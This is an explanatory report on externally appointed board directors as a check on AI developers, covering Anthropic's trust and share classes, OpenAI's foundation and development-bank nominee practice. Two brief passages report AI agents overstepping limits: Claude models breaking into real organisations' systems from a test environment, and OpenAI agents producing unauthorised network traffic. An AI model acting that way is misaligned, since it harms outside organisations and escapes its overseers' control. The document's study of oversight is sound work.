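# Externally appointed directors as an oversight mechanism for AI developers

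## Externally appointed directors and why they are proposed for AI developers

An externally appointed director is a voting member of a company's board chosen by a body outside the company's management. That body, the appointer, may be an investor, a government, a charity or a trust, and it can usually remove the director too. Development banks have for decades placed such directors on the boards of companies they finance, and governments have placed them on the boards of banks they rescued. More recently, lawyers and AI researchers have proposed them for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. They hope a director who does not depend on the founders or investors would vote against a dangerous decision. Two of these companies already have a version of this arrangement. A trust elects most of the directors of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a nonprofit foundation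 appoints the directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

### What a board does

A board of directors holds the highest authority inside a company, within limits that the law and the shareholders set. It hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can fire them. It approves decisions too large to leave to managers, such as mergers, new share issues and the yearly budget. It also oversees risk, which means checking that management has a working way to spot and handle dangers.

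A board supervises the executives who run the company. In private firms, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, the owners set the mission and find effective directors, who delegate most or all of the execution to managers. A typical board meets a handful of times a year, and most of what its members know about the business comes from the executives they supervise. An AI developer's board might approve the money for a data centre, or a policy on which test results should hold back a release, but it would seldom decide how to train a model. It also picks the chief executive who applies the release policy.

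People have long complained that boards supervise badly. *Directors Who Do Not Direct* (1934), by William O. Douglas, later a US Supreme Court justice, opened with the already popular theme that directors should either direct or answer to the public for their neglect. To fix this, some people wanted boards made up mainly of managers, who knew the business intimately, while others wanted a smaller group with a stronger sense of responsibility. Anyone designing a board still faces the problem that the insiders who know the most about the company are also the least free to object.

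Externally appointed directors are easily confused with other people who sit in on board meetings or oversee the board. An independent director, for example, has no material tie to management or a major shareholder, but is normally chosen by the board itself. When OpenAI enlarged its board in March 2024, the sitting directors chose Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, and no outside body could recall her.

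At large German companies such as Volkswagen, employees elect half of the supervisory board, the upper of two boards. The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras wants workers to have a comparable voice at AI companies. Directors elected by employees know the company from the inside, though at an AI developer they probably also own shares in it.

A board observer attends meetings and reads the board papers but has no vote. Laird (2023) reported in *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise* that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, obtained an observer seat in November 2023. Microsoft later gave up the seat, according to McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*.

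A regulator is outside the company and gets its powers from statute. The Swiss financial supervisor FINMA could give orders to the bank Credit Suisse, which no single director could do. FINMA had voiced concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, take the case as a reminder that having a power is not enough if it isn't used. A director has much weaker powers than FINMA had, but a board seat means the director can hear of a decision, and argue about it, before the company takes it.

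### The harm a board can leave out

Economists use the term "externality" for harm to people outside a transaction. McDonnell and Rozenshtein, two law professors, see such harms from AI at every scale. An AI system may give one user bad health advice. People may use AI to spread propaganda or to watch whole populations. At the extreme, AI could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, or autonomous AI agents could act against humanity.

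A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its shareholders can benefit from a risk that is bad for the world as a whole. Suppose an early release would earn a developer $1 billion but carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, five times what the release would earn. If the developer is worth $50 billion, however, its own expected loss is only $500 million, so even a careful and honest board could judge the release a good decision for shareholders.

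Corporate law does little to counter the pressure to put profit first. In Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, the prevailing norm is that directors should maximise shareholders' returns. Judges rarely second-guess decisions that directors make in good faith, so a board has room to be cautious. But McDonnell and Rozenshtein think other norms and habits keep managers focused on profit. They also expect little from the public benefit corporation, a company form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests, because they think nothing in it would stop a company from using public benefit as a pretext.

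Delay is expensive for an AI developer that has already committed money. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a news site, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A director chosen by an investor in such plans has much more reason to consider the cost of a delay than the harm to people outside the company.

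Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. This objection would matter even if Altman were right that the benefits outweigh the harms, because it concerns who makes the decision.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein give several reasons to doubt that regulation alone is enough. Officials may understand AI even less well than regulators usually understand an industry, and may come to adopt the companies' view of it. Developers can move their research abroad. A government that wants AI for military use may itself prefer fast development. These are reasons to add a check inside the company, but McDonnell and Rozenshtein do not suggest that it could replace regulation, and they worry that an impressive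 governance structure could lull regulators into doing too little.

Competition between developers is a harder problem for the idea. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest AI developers said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. If an outside director blocks a model at one company and a rival releases a similar one a month later, the block has delayed the public's exposure to such a model by only a month. McDonnell and Rozenshtein accept this point and suggest that governments could favour developers with stronger governance or, at the extreme, allow only those developers to build advanced AI.

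The objection does not apply to every decision, because some harms come from one company's own carelessness. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems from a test environment. An outside firm ran the environment, which turned out to be connected to the internet. A director who had insisted on checking for an internet connection would have prevented the harm, whatever competitors did.

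### Christopher Stone's public directors

The fullest early design for such directors comes from Christopher Stone, who taught law at the University of Southern California and whose book *Where the Law Ends* appeared in 1975. Normington (1976) recalled in a review that critics at the time were blaming corporations for pollution, unsafe products, bribery, financial fraud and even inflation.

Stone began by arguing that punishment fails to control companies. A fine comes out of the company's funds, and he knew of no evidence that shareholders then threw out the managers responsible. Courts and legislatures also tend to set penalties at roughly the damage done, so companies can treat them as a business cost and are seldom deterred. Prosecuting individuals works no better, because subordinates filter out bad news before it reaches senior people, who can then plead ignorance, and insurance or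 the company itself often covers whatever a court makes them pay. According to Hirschtick's *The Conscience of a Corporation* (1976), Stone concluded that the law should intervene inside the company to change how it makes decisions.

He first wanted to rebuild the ordinary board by removing managers from it, adding members with no financial interest in the company, writing down directors' duties, and giving more information to directors and their own staffs.

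The largest companies would also have to seat what he called general public directors. A new Federal Corporations Commission would appoint them, with the number depending on each company's sales or assets. Based on the 1973 Fortune rankings, the rule would have covered 262 companies. Each director would work half-time, far more than an ordinary director does, and have a staff. Hirschtick counts nine functions, including acting as the corporation's "super-ego", checking that it obeyed the law and running a hotline for whistle-blowers.

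Stone proposed a second office, the special public director, for narrower problems. A court or an agency would appoint one to a company that had repeatedly broken the law, or to companies in an industry with a particular hazard, such as the danger asbestos poses to workers' health. Courts had already done almost the same thing in some cases under another name. California judges could also appoint a provisional director to break a deadlocked board, but that power dealt with quarrels among shareholders, not the company's effect on outsiders. The special public director fits AI developers better than Stone's other design because the hazard is specific, so the appointer can look for someone who understands it, and because the job has limits.

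Reviewers mainly criticized the proposal's scope. Hirschtick, who admired the book, thought it asked too much of the general public directors. Stone partly agreed, but answered that the scheme would be worthwhile even if it served only as a "more obtrusive, nagging reminder" of what companies owe to society. That answer is weak when the aim is to prevent an accident, because a company can be reminded of its duties and still release the product.

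Other critics rejected the premise, arguing that a corporation owes its shareholders as much profit as the law allows, and that legislators should change the law if it allows too much. Stone replied that no one had promised shareholders profit by every possible means, and that customers cannot punish a company in the market for harm they never notice. Stone had also not settled which level of government should act, and Hirschtick pointed out that companies would move their registration to whichever state did not impose the rules. A state could prevent this by applying its rules to every company that did business there, or Congress could pass a federal code. AI developers could similarly avoid such rules by moving to another country.

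Legal opinion stayed undecided. Alfred Conard, a law professor at Michigan, wrote in *Reflections on Public Interest Directors* (1977) that the idea's time had perhaps not come but that nobody could ignore it any longer. Congress never created Stone's commission, so there is no record of how general public directors perform, and the evidence has to come from similar arrangements.

### Public seats at AI companies

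The idea returned after OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then took him back. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, called for an "inclusive set of people" on AI companies' boards who could see what is going on and act differently from regulators. The Corporate Governance Institute's *Boards of AI companies* reports his remark but questions the proposal, on the grounds that members of the public would disrupt a board of executives and experts, and that the other directors might see them as a nuisance well before they did any good.

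Bengio presumably wants these directors to be something of a nuisance. Their competence is a more serious worry, and Stone's half-time post with a staff was one way to address it. Bengio also didn't expect board seats to provide enough oversight on their own. *For true AI governance, we need to avoid a single point*, Bengio's newspaper article on the same crisis, includes a national regulator, civil society, independent academics and the international community in its list of overseers.

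Others drew different lessons from the episode. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman, concluded that self-governance is not enough without regulation, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas discuss "the sluggish bureaucracy of state regulation" and directors appointed by the companies themselves, and have little faith in either. They prefer corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity.

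McDonnell and Rozenshtein make the most concrete proposal, in which the government would appoint one or a few directors, but never a majority. This would give regulators information and some say in decisions without control of the company. They compare it to a proposal to give bank regulators a golden share (a share with special rights) in banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. Employees or AI safety organisations could fill such seats instead. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 goes much further and would let a public commission block company decisions, according to McNeal (2026) in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*.

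### What has to hold for a refusal to work

Suppose the managers of an AI developer want to release a model that an outside director thinks is unsafe. For the director to stop the release, seven conditions must all hold: a secure seat, a capable person, a clear loyalty, adequate information, a power to block, a well-motivated appointer and some way to enforce the refusal. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all seven would hold a little less than half the time. At 80% each, all seven would hold about one time in five. Real conditions are not independent, since a serious appointer will probably also insist on good information, but a weakness in any one of them can still prevent the director from stopping the release.

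An externally appointed director first needs a secure seat. If founders or investors can abolish it by rewriting the company's charter, the director may be gone before a vote. The director must also be able to understand a technical safety report and hold a position against a room of specialists. Finally, the director must know whom to serve, which may not be obvious. The legal scholars Gelter and Helleringer, whose work Jotwell reviews, found that every major jurisdiction they knew of imposes much the same duty of loyalty on all directors, including government representatives. A director whom the state appoints to protect the public therefore still owes that duty to the company.

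The warning also has to reach the director in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, in May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under test, but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. A director who relied on those engineers would have learned of the danger no earlier. Even a director who knows of a danger can do little without the power to block a decision, because the majority can outvote one director and merely record the objection. The director needs enough allies to win the vote, or a rule that the company cannot proceed without the director's consent.

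Appointers have their own aims. A government in a military race, for example, might appoint a director to speed the company up. According to Board Agenda's summary of an argument by the law scholar Roberto Tallarita, independence from investors and executives is not enough, because directors also need a positive reason to pursue the social goal.

Finally, the decision has to remain in force even though investors may threaten to withdraw their money, staff may threaten to leave, and a rival may offer to hire them all. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had the votes to dismiss Altman and did so, but he was chief executive again within a week.

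## Who fills the board seats at AI developers and who can take them back

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. The seven co-founders have enough votes to elect the other three, so ordinary shareholders cannot choose any director unless the founders vote the same way or disagree among themselves.

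In the week of Anthropic's listing, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* who can say no at the company when commercial pressure and caution conflict. Formally, the four directors chosen by the trust can. But between 2023 and October 2026, the trust had four directors in office for only about five weeks. A committee that includes Anthropic's president can also now send the trust's choice for one of the four seats to an employee vote.

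### Five classes of share

Anthropic separates ownership from control by issuing five classes of share. It described them in October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that US law requires before a listing. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on matters put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Share of profits |
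|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
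| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust's formal power over the board comes entirely from the Class T share, which has no expiry date. The trust has no vote on other shareholder matters. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that the trust has held the right to four seats since February 2026.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. If managers plan to release a model that the trustees think is dangerous, the trustees can advise against it and replace directors who support it, but they cannot forbid the release. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, therefore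 overstates the trust's power when it says the trust can stop the company's decisions.

The founders' Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. The founders' candidate for a seat would therefore win even if every holder of Class A shares voted against them. The founders also have Class A votes of their own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of the company. By those figures, the founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their own stake, which would not affect the Class F vote.

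The founders can use this power only if most of them agree. Otherwise, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and ordinary shareholders in effect decide. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Anthropic's directors will then serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. That would slow down anyone who bought up shares to take over the board.

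The founders acquired this voting power only with the listing. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people familiar with the plan, who said it was meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. The following month, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

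Outside investors lost the most from the change. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares, which venture investors usually buy, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Under earlier versions of the company's charter, certain decisions listed in a private agreement needed the consent of either that director or 61% of the board, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. On a seven-seat board, 61% means five directors, one more than the trust elects. The trust's majority could therefore have blocked such a decision but not approved one alone.

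Amazon now owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but neither has a general vote on its Class N shares. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, also received Class N shares when they bought $26 billion of stock alongside the listing. These investors can still pressure Anthropic through their contracts. Several supply chips or computing capacity, and Zinner notes that their agreements govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier has used its contract to influence the company.

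### Counting the votes

The trust's four seats are the smallest majority on a board of seven, so it needs all of them filled to hold that majority. In October 2026 it had three directors in office: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat was empty. The other three directors were Razavi; the chief executive, Dario Amodei; and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, who chairs the board.

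Suppose the three trust directors had opposed a release and the other three directors, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had supported it. The charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break ties, as loops describes, so Amodei would have decided the vote in favour of the release. If the fourth trust seat had been filled by a director who also opposed the release, the board would have rejected it four to three.

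Directors do not always side with whoever appointed them, so Razavi might have opposed the release, or Liddell might have supported it. The count shows how much the trust's directors can do without persuading anyone else, which is very little while a seat is empty.

If the listed company has kept the tie-break, every future vacancy among the trust's directors will have the same effect. If it has dropped the rule, a tied vote fails, because a board normally needs a majority to act. The trust's three directors could then block anything that requires the board's approval, such as funding for a new data centre. They could not stop a release that managers already had permission to make, because withdrawing that permission would require a majority.

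Anthropic could easily prevent an empty seat from reducing the trust's voting power on the board. Delaware law lets a charter give some directors more than one vote, so Anthropic's charter could let the trust's remaining directors share the empty seat's vote.

Even with all the seats filled, the trust cannot freely choose all four of its directors. One of them is a "designated" director. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that when the trust picks this director, or dismisses the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse its approval and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trust can therefore fill only a minority of the board, three of seven seats, on its own authority.

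Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee, which can contest one of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's choices of director. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust has that power, so Amodei is allowed to serve on the committee.

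There is a reasonable case for this check. Shareholders do not elect the trustees. If the trustees chose badly, or if someone with other aims influenced them, the rule would stop them from changing the whole majority unopposed. It also protects the designated director from dismissal for being more cautious than the trustees like.

But employees are a doubtful choice of referee. They depend on the company's managers for their jobs, and many own its shares. Stokel-Walker recalls that an employee revolt helped to bring Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. A candidate known for wanting to slow down releases could struggle to win votes from people whose savings depend on those releases. If the seat stayed empty during the dispute, the board would again be split three against three.

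In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as the Class F share exists, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. For the designated seat, this follows from the procedure if the committee sides with the founders.

### How slowly the trust filled its seats

The original plan, which the trust's designers described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), let the trustees fill one of five board seats at first, then two, and finally three. Each step would take effect after a set time or once the company had raised a set amount of money. The charter also entitled the trustees to advance notice of some important board decisions.

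The trust made its first appointment, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024. It appointed Hastings a year later and Liddell in February 2026, by which time the board had grown to seven seats. Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026, which gave the trust's directors a majority for the first time. Kreps left on 22 May, ending the majority after 38 days, and the trust had still not replaced him by late October.

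During most of the company's rapid growth, directors whom the trust had not chosen could outvote or at least match its appointees. This was partly intended, since the designers wanted the trustees to gain experience before they gained control. The gap after Kreps left is harder to defend, because the trustees had the right to appoint a fourth director, and while they left it unused, the chief executive had the deciding vote in any even split.

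Finding a suitable person takes time. The candidate must be willing to oppose a famous chief executive, should understand the technology, and ideally has no stake in a competitor. But the trustees could have kept a list of approved candidates, as many boards do in case they suddenly lose their chief executive.

### Who chooses the trustees

The trustees choose their own successors, with no involvement from shareholders or the government. The trust has five places, and the existing trustees fill a vacancy by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit.

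The trustees have no financial reason to favour a quick release. When the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, Anthropic (2026) said that its members hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. This is unusual even among outside appointers. A development bank that appoints a director, for example, normally has money in that director's company.

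This independence also means nobody outside the trust is responsible for its quality. A majority of the trustees can decline to reappoint a colleague, but if most of them lose interest or become too friendly with management, the ordinary process cannot replace them. While only four places are filled, two trustees can block the appointment of a fifth.

Most trustees have not stayed long. Of the five original members, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, the head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and now the trust's chair, remained in October 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined later and had also left by then. Shah served alongside Bernanke, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported Stubbs's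 appointment on 21 October, four weeks before the listing. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

A new trustee has to rely on the company to explain what it has done and why. Two of the four trustees have been in office for less than six months, so Shah's longer experience presumably matters a great deal.

Anthropic describes the trust in its filing as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its expertise is weakest in AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, was a leading researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, but he left in 2024. None of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in that field, although Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on security, and could surely follow a technical argument. Mowshowitz thinks the trust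 looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

This would matter less if the trust's directors supplied the missing knowledge, but their backgrounds are in media, corporate finance and medicine. Narasimhan has the most relevant experience. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, as Anthropic stressed when it announced his appointment. Drug companies have to prove that a product is safe before they can sell it, so his experience should help him ask what evidence a release needs, even if someone else has to judge that evidence.

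### Can shareholders undo the trust?

According to their 2023 account, the trust's designers let a large enough majority of shareholders change its terms without the trustees' consent. The trustees could also agree on changes with the shareholders. Until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, they could agree on changes with the directors instead.

The designers called the last of these routes a failsafe. Self-appointed trustees might prove incompetent or stubborn, and investors would be reluctant to put billions of dollars into a company that such people controlled permanently. The designers also described the trust as "a kind of modest experiment", which suggests they wanted to be able to end it. They made the required majority rise over time, so that the trust would become harder to remove as the company's technology became more powerful.

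Critics replied that the failsafe could make the trust powerless. The trust exists to resist investors when profit and safety conflict, which is when investors would have most reason to abolish it. They might not even need to vote, because trustees who believed that an awkward director would provoke the shareholders into action might appoint an agreeable one instead, and nobody outside would know.

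The strength of this objection depends on the size of the majority required and on who holds the votes. If the rule required 85% and two large investors owned 16% each, either could protect the trust by refusing to join the others. If it required 60%, a handful of funds might be able to end the trust. Outsiders could not do this calculation because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement.

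The debate was still going on when Anthropic began the process of going public. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that found Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, although Anthropic had not solved the underlying tension. According to the paper, the key difference was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust.

The 2026 filings answered part of the objection. loops examined the charter Anthropic adopted shortly before the listing and found nothing that let other shareholders override the trust. Anthropic could convert the Class T share into an ordinary one, but only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several share classes. loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was still private in early October.

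The listing then changed who could use such a power. If the override depends on the general vote, outside shareholders can no longer reach a majority on their own, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the vote. The founders start with 50.1%. If the rule required 75% of the general vote, they would also need about half of the Class A votes, and at 85% they would need about 70% of them, though they own some of those shares themselves.

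The possibility that Amazon or Google would vote to abolish the trust is therefore now much less of a concern. A dispute between the trust and the founders is a more serious danger, and a more likely one, because the founders run the company whose decisions the trust's directors are supposed to check. The founders may well be more careful than ordinary investors, since they set up the trust and gave investors less control than investors usually demand, but a safeguard against risky decisions still has to work when the founders are wrong.

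Anthropic's filing also covers the possibility that the Class T share passes from the trust to someone with no commitment to the company's mission. The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, KSL reports. Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". But the new holder would choose the people who decide what the public benefit requires.

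### OpenAI's foundation and its two boards

On paper, OpenAI gives the body that appoints its directors more power. In October 2025 it turned its operating business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and its nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation has special rights to appoint every director of OpenAI Group and can remove any of them at any time. This control does not depend on the roughly 26% of shares it received. No company committee can put the Foundation's choices to an employee vote.

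The two boards had nearly the same members when the new structure took effect. Everyone on the company's board, including Altman, the chief executive, also sat on the Foundation's board. Only Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. If the company's directors had unanimously approved a dangerous release and the Foundation's board had then met to consider dismissing them, every member except Kolter would have been judging their own vote.

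One advantage of shared membership is that the Foundation's directors know what the company is doing, while a trustee at Anthropic has to wait for someone to report it. But an appointer can correct a board only if it can disagree with that board, and it seldom will when the two share members. Altman sits on both boards, which makes this worse because he helps govern the body that appoints his supervisors.

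The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could influence the arrangement because they supervise charities in their states. Both let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. The Foundation had to keep its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. It also kept its safety committee, which Kolter chairs and which can halt a release. Kolter received the right to observe the company's board meetings. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

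Under these conditions, a public official outside OpenAI has a say in whether the appointer keeps its powers, which Anthropic's structure does not provide for. How useful this is depends on the official, and attorneys general in both states change with elections and have many other duties. One commentator quoted in Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the October 2025 agreement because the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

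### The other large developers

Founders often keep control when they sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic and OpenAI are unusual because they also have a body with a public purpose that appoints directors. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, have no such body. A director at one of these companies who opposed the founder would need the founder's votes to keep the seat.

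| Company | AI developer it owns | Who elects the board | Who holds the most votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Google DeepMind | Shareholders | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about half between them |
| Meta | Meta's own AI laboratories | Shareholders | Founder Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority |
| SpaceX | xAI | Shareholders | Founder Elon Musk, with a majority |

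## How development banks choose, brief and pay their directors

The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) has placed directors on company boards since it began investing in 1991, so it has had decades to work out how to find, brief and pay them. It is a development finance institution, a publicly owned lender and investor that takes stakes in private companies in poorer or transition economies. In December 2020 it had 100 board roles across 94 investments. By comparison, Anthropic's trust had appointed four directors in total by October 2026.

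The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) had not worked out its approach to nominee directors very well. Development finance uses that term for directors whom an investor puts forward. *EBRD's Nominee Director Programme* (Becker, Keenan and Lakshina, 2021) was the first review of the bank's nominee directors. The three reviewers worked in EBRD's evaluation department, which reports to the bank's own board rather than its managers. They read internal documents, interviewed staff and directors, and studied 14 investments closely. They also sent a survey to 186 people, both directors and the bankers who manage them, and 95 replied.

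### Why a lender wants a seat

The EBRD's founding treaty forbids it to take a controlling stake or run a company unless its investment is in danger. It usually buys between 5% and 35% of the shares and plans to sell them after four to seven years. A majority owner can outvote it on almost anything, so the bank often negotiates for a board seat before it invests. It had a board seat in 49% of its direct shareholdings.

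At first, EBRD used its board seats mainly to monitor its investments. Guidelines from 1994 added other uses, such as settling differences between investors or giving technical advice to a local bank. Since 2013, EBRD has also wanted its directors to help carry out a "value creation plan", a set of business targets that it agrees with the company. Many companies also accept a governance action plan, which lists fixes for weaknesses that EBRD's lawyers found before the investment, such as the lack of an audit committee.

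A development bank cannot tell its nominee how to vote, because a director's first duty is to the company. According to Becker and colleagues, the bank can only choose the nominee, replace them and explain what it hopes to achieve. Careful selection and briefing therefore matter more for a nominee than for an employee, who has to follow instructions.

### From shortlist to exit

When EBRD buys a stake in a company and needs a director for its board, the banker in charge of the deal has to find one, usually before the bank gives its final approval. There is seldom time to advertise, so the banker asks around. EBRD's rules call for a shortlist of at least three people, including at least one from the bank's two lists of candidates. Both lists were Excel files that only a few staff controlled. Some bankers did not know the lists existed, and 44% of the main list's users rated it less than useful.

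An EBRD banker will probably choose a colleague as director, because a colleague understands the bank's aims and may already know the client. In December 2020, 58% of the directors were current EBRD staff, 20% were former staff and 22% came from outside. Three private equity firms told the evaluators that they too preferred their own staff or people they had worked with before.

EBRD restricts who can take the seat. Members of the deal team can take it only if the company has few shareholders. Since 2019 the bank has also barred its senior managers, who might otherwise help approve a new loan to a company whose board they sat on. If the food company lists on a stock exchange, an outsider must take over the seat.

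The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, relies less on its own staff. It estimated in 2020 that current staff, former staff and outsiders each held about a third of its seats. Its central Nominee Directorship Center keeps a network of experienced directors. The team managing an investment, which has to stay on good terms with the client, sets the criteria, but the Center finds and vets candidates and the head of equity for that industry makes the final choice.

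IFC's nominees typically serve no more than six years on a board, which probably helps stop them from growing too attached to the company's managers. An outsider can sit on up to three IFC boards at once. To leave enough time for the work, nobody should sit on more than five company boards of any kind.

Once EBRD has chosen its director for the food company, it provides training, which lasts two days for staff and half a day for outsiders, who know the bank least. Under the bank's rules, directors should also get a briefing on their role, the bank's goals and the reports it expects. Becker and colleagues found no evidence that deal teams routinely prepared this briefing. Most directors (83%) heard their objectives in a meeting. Only 13 of 52 had seen the value creation plan, although under the bank's manual they are responsible for making sure that management carries it out.

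EBRD (2021) defended this last practice in its reply to the review, saying that sharing a whole plan with everyone involved is unnecessary and can often do harm. That is plausible, since a plan may cover how the bank intends to sell its shares, but directors cannot check progress against targets they have not seen.

After each board meeting, the director has seven days to send the bank a report. About three-quarters of the directors who answered said they did so every time, while a fifth wrote only when something significant had happened. Some reports were far too detailed and others nearly empty. The standard form has sections on the company's performance, the main decisions and the quality of its management, but none on the director's own objectives.

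EBRD's rules have also required a yearly assessment of each director since 2017. In the 14 cases, the evaluators found no written assessment of any director who worked for the bank. Before renewing an outside director's contract, the bank asked for a couple of sentences about them. When EBRD sells its shares in the food company and the director leaves, nobody writes up what the director achieved. The next banker who considers the same person has to rely on what colleagues remember.

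The evaluators heard that the deal's banker will also replace a nominee early if either the banker or the company finds the nominee unsatisfactory. This makes sense when the director's main job is to help the company grow. But an AI developer's managers may find a director unsatisfactory because the director keeps asking for more safety tests.

The Private Infrastructure Development Group, another development finance organisation, has a stricter procedure for its own board. Its *Appointment and Evaluation of Directors and Committee Members Policy* (2026) requires a written description of the person wanted, the same interview structure for every candidate, a scoring sheet and a record of the decision. Directors serve three-year terms, with at most two extensions. Before recommending that a director stay or go, a committee must have a fair assessment of their performance from the previous three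 months. The owners make the final decision and can still remove a director, but the rule forces anyone who wants a director removed to write down the reasons.

### Unpaid staff and modest fees

EBRD staff get no extra pay for serving as directors. Yet 61% of the directors who answered, staff and outsiders together, spent more than a month of the working year on a single board. Some did the work in the evenings and at weekends. Of the staff nominees, 65% took the job to develop their careers, and 72% felt the bank did not reward them for it.

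EBRD refused to change this, arguing that its bankers already value the experience and that extra pay could attract people who wanted the money more than the work. The argument has some merit, but a banker who serves as a director to advance their career also has a reason to avoid a quarrel with an important client.

When the director is an outsider, the company typically pays the director's fee to EBRD, which passes it on. The bank rarely tops the fee up to market rates. Most outsiders (63%) were broadly satisfied, though one complained that the other directors on the same board received share options. EBRD's arrangement helps oversight because a director whose contract and pay come from the appointer depends less on the company's managers. Share options would give the director the same interest in a rising share price that the managers have.

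The whole programme was cheap, costing about €1.1 million in 2019, excluding EBRD staff time. That is about 0.06% of the €1.94 billion the bank had initially invested in the companies where it held seats at the end of 2020. None of the budget was specifically for recruitment, computer systems or learning from past appointments.

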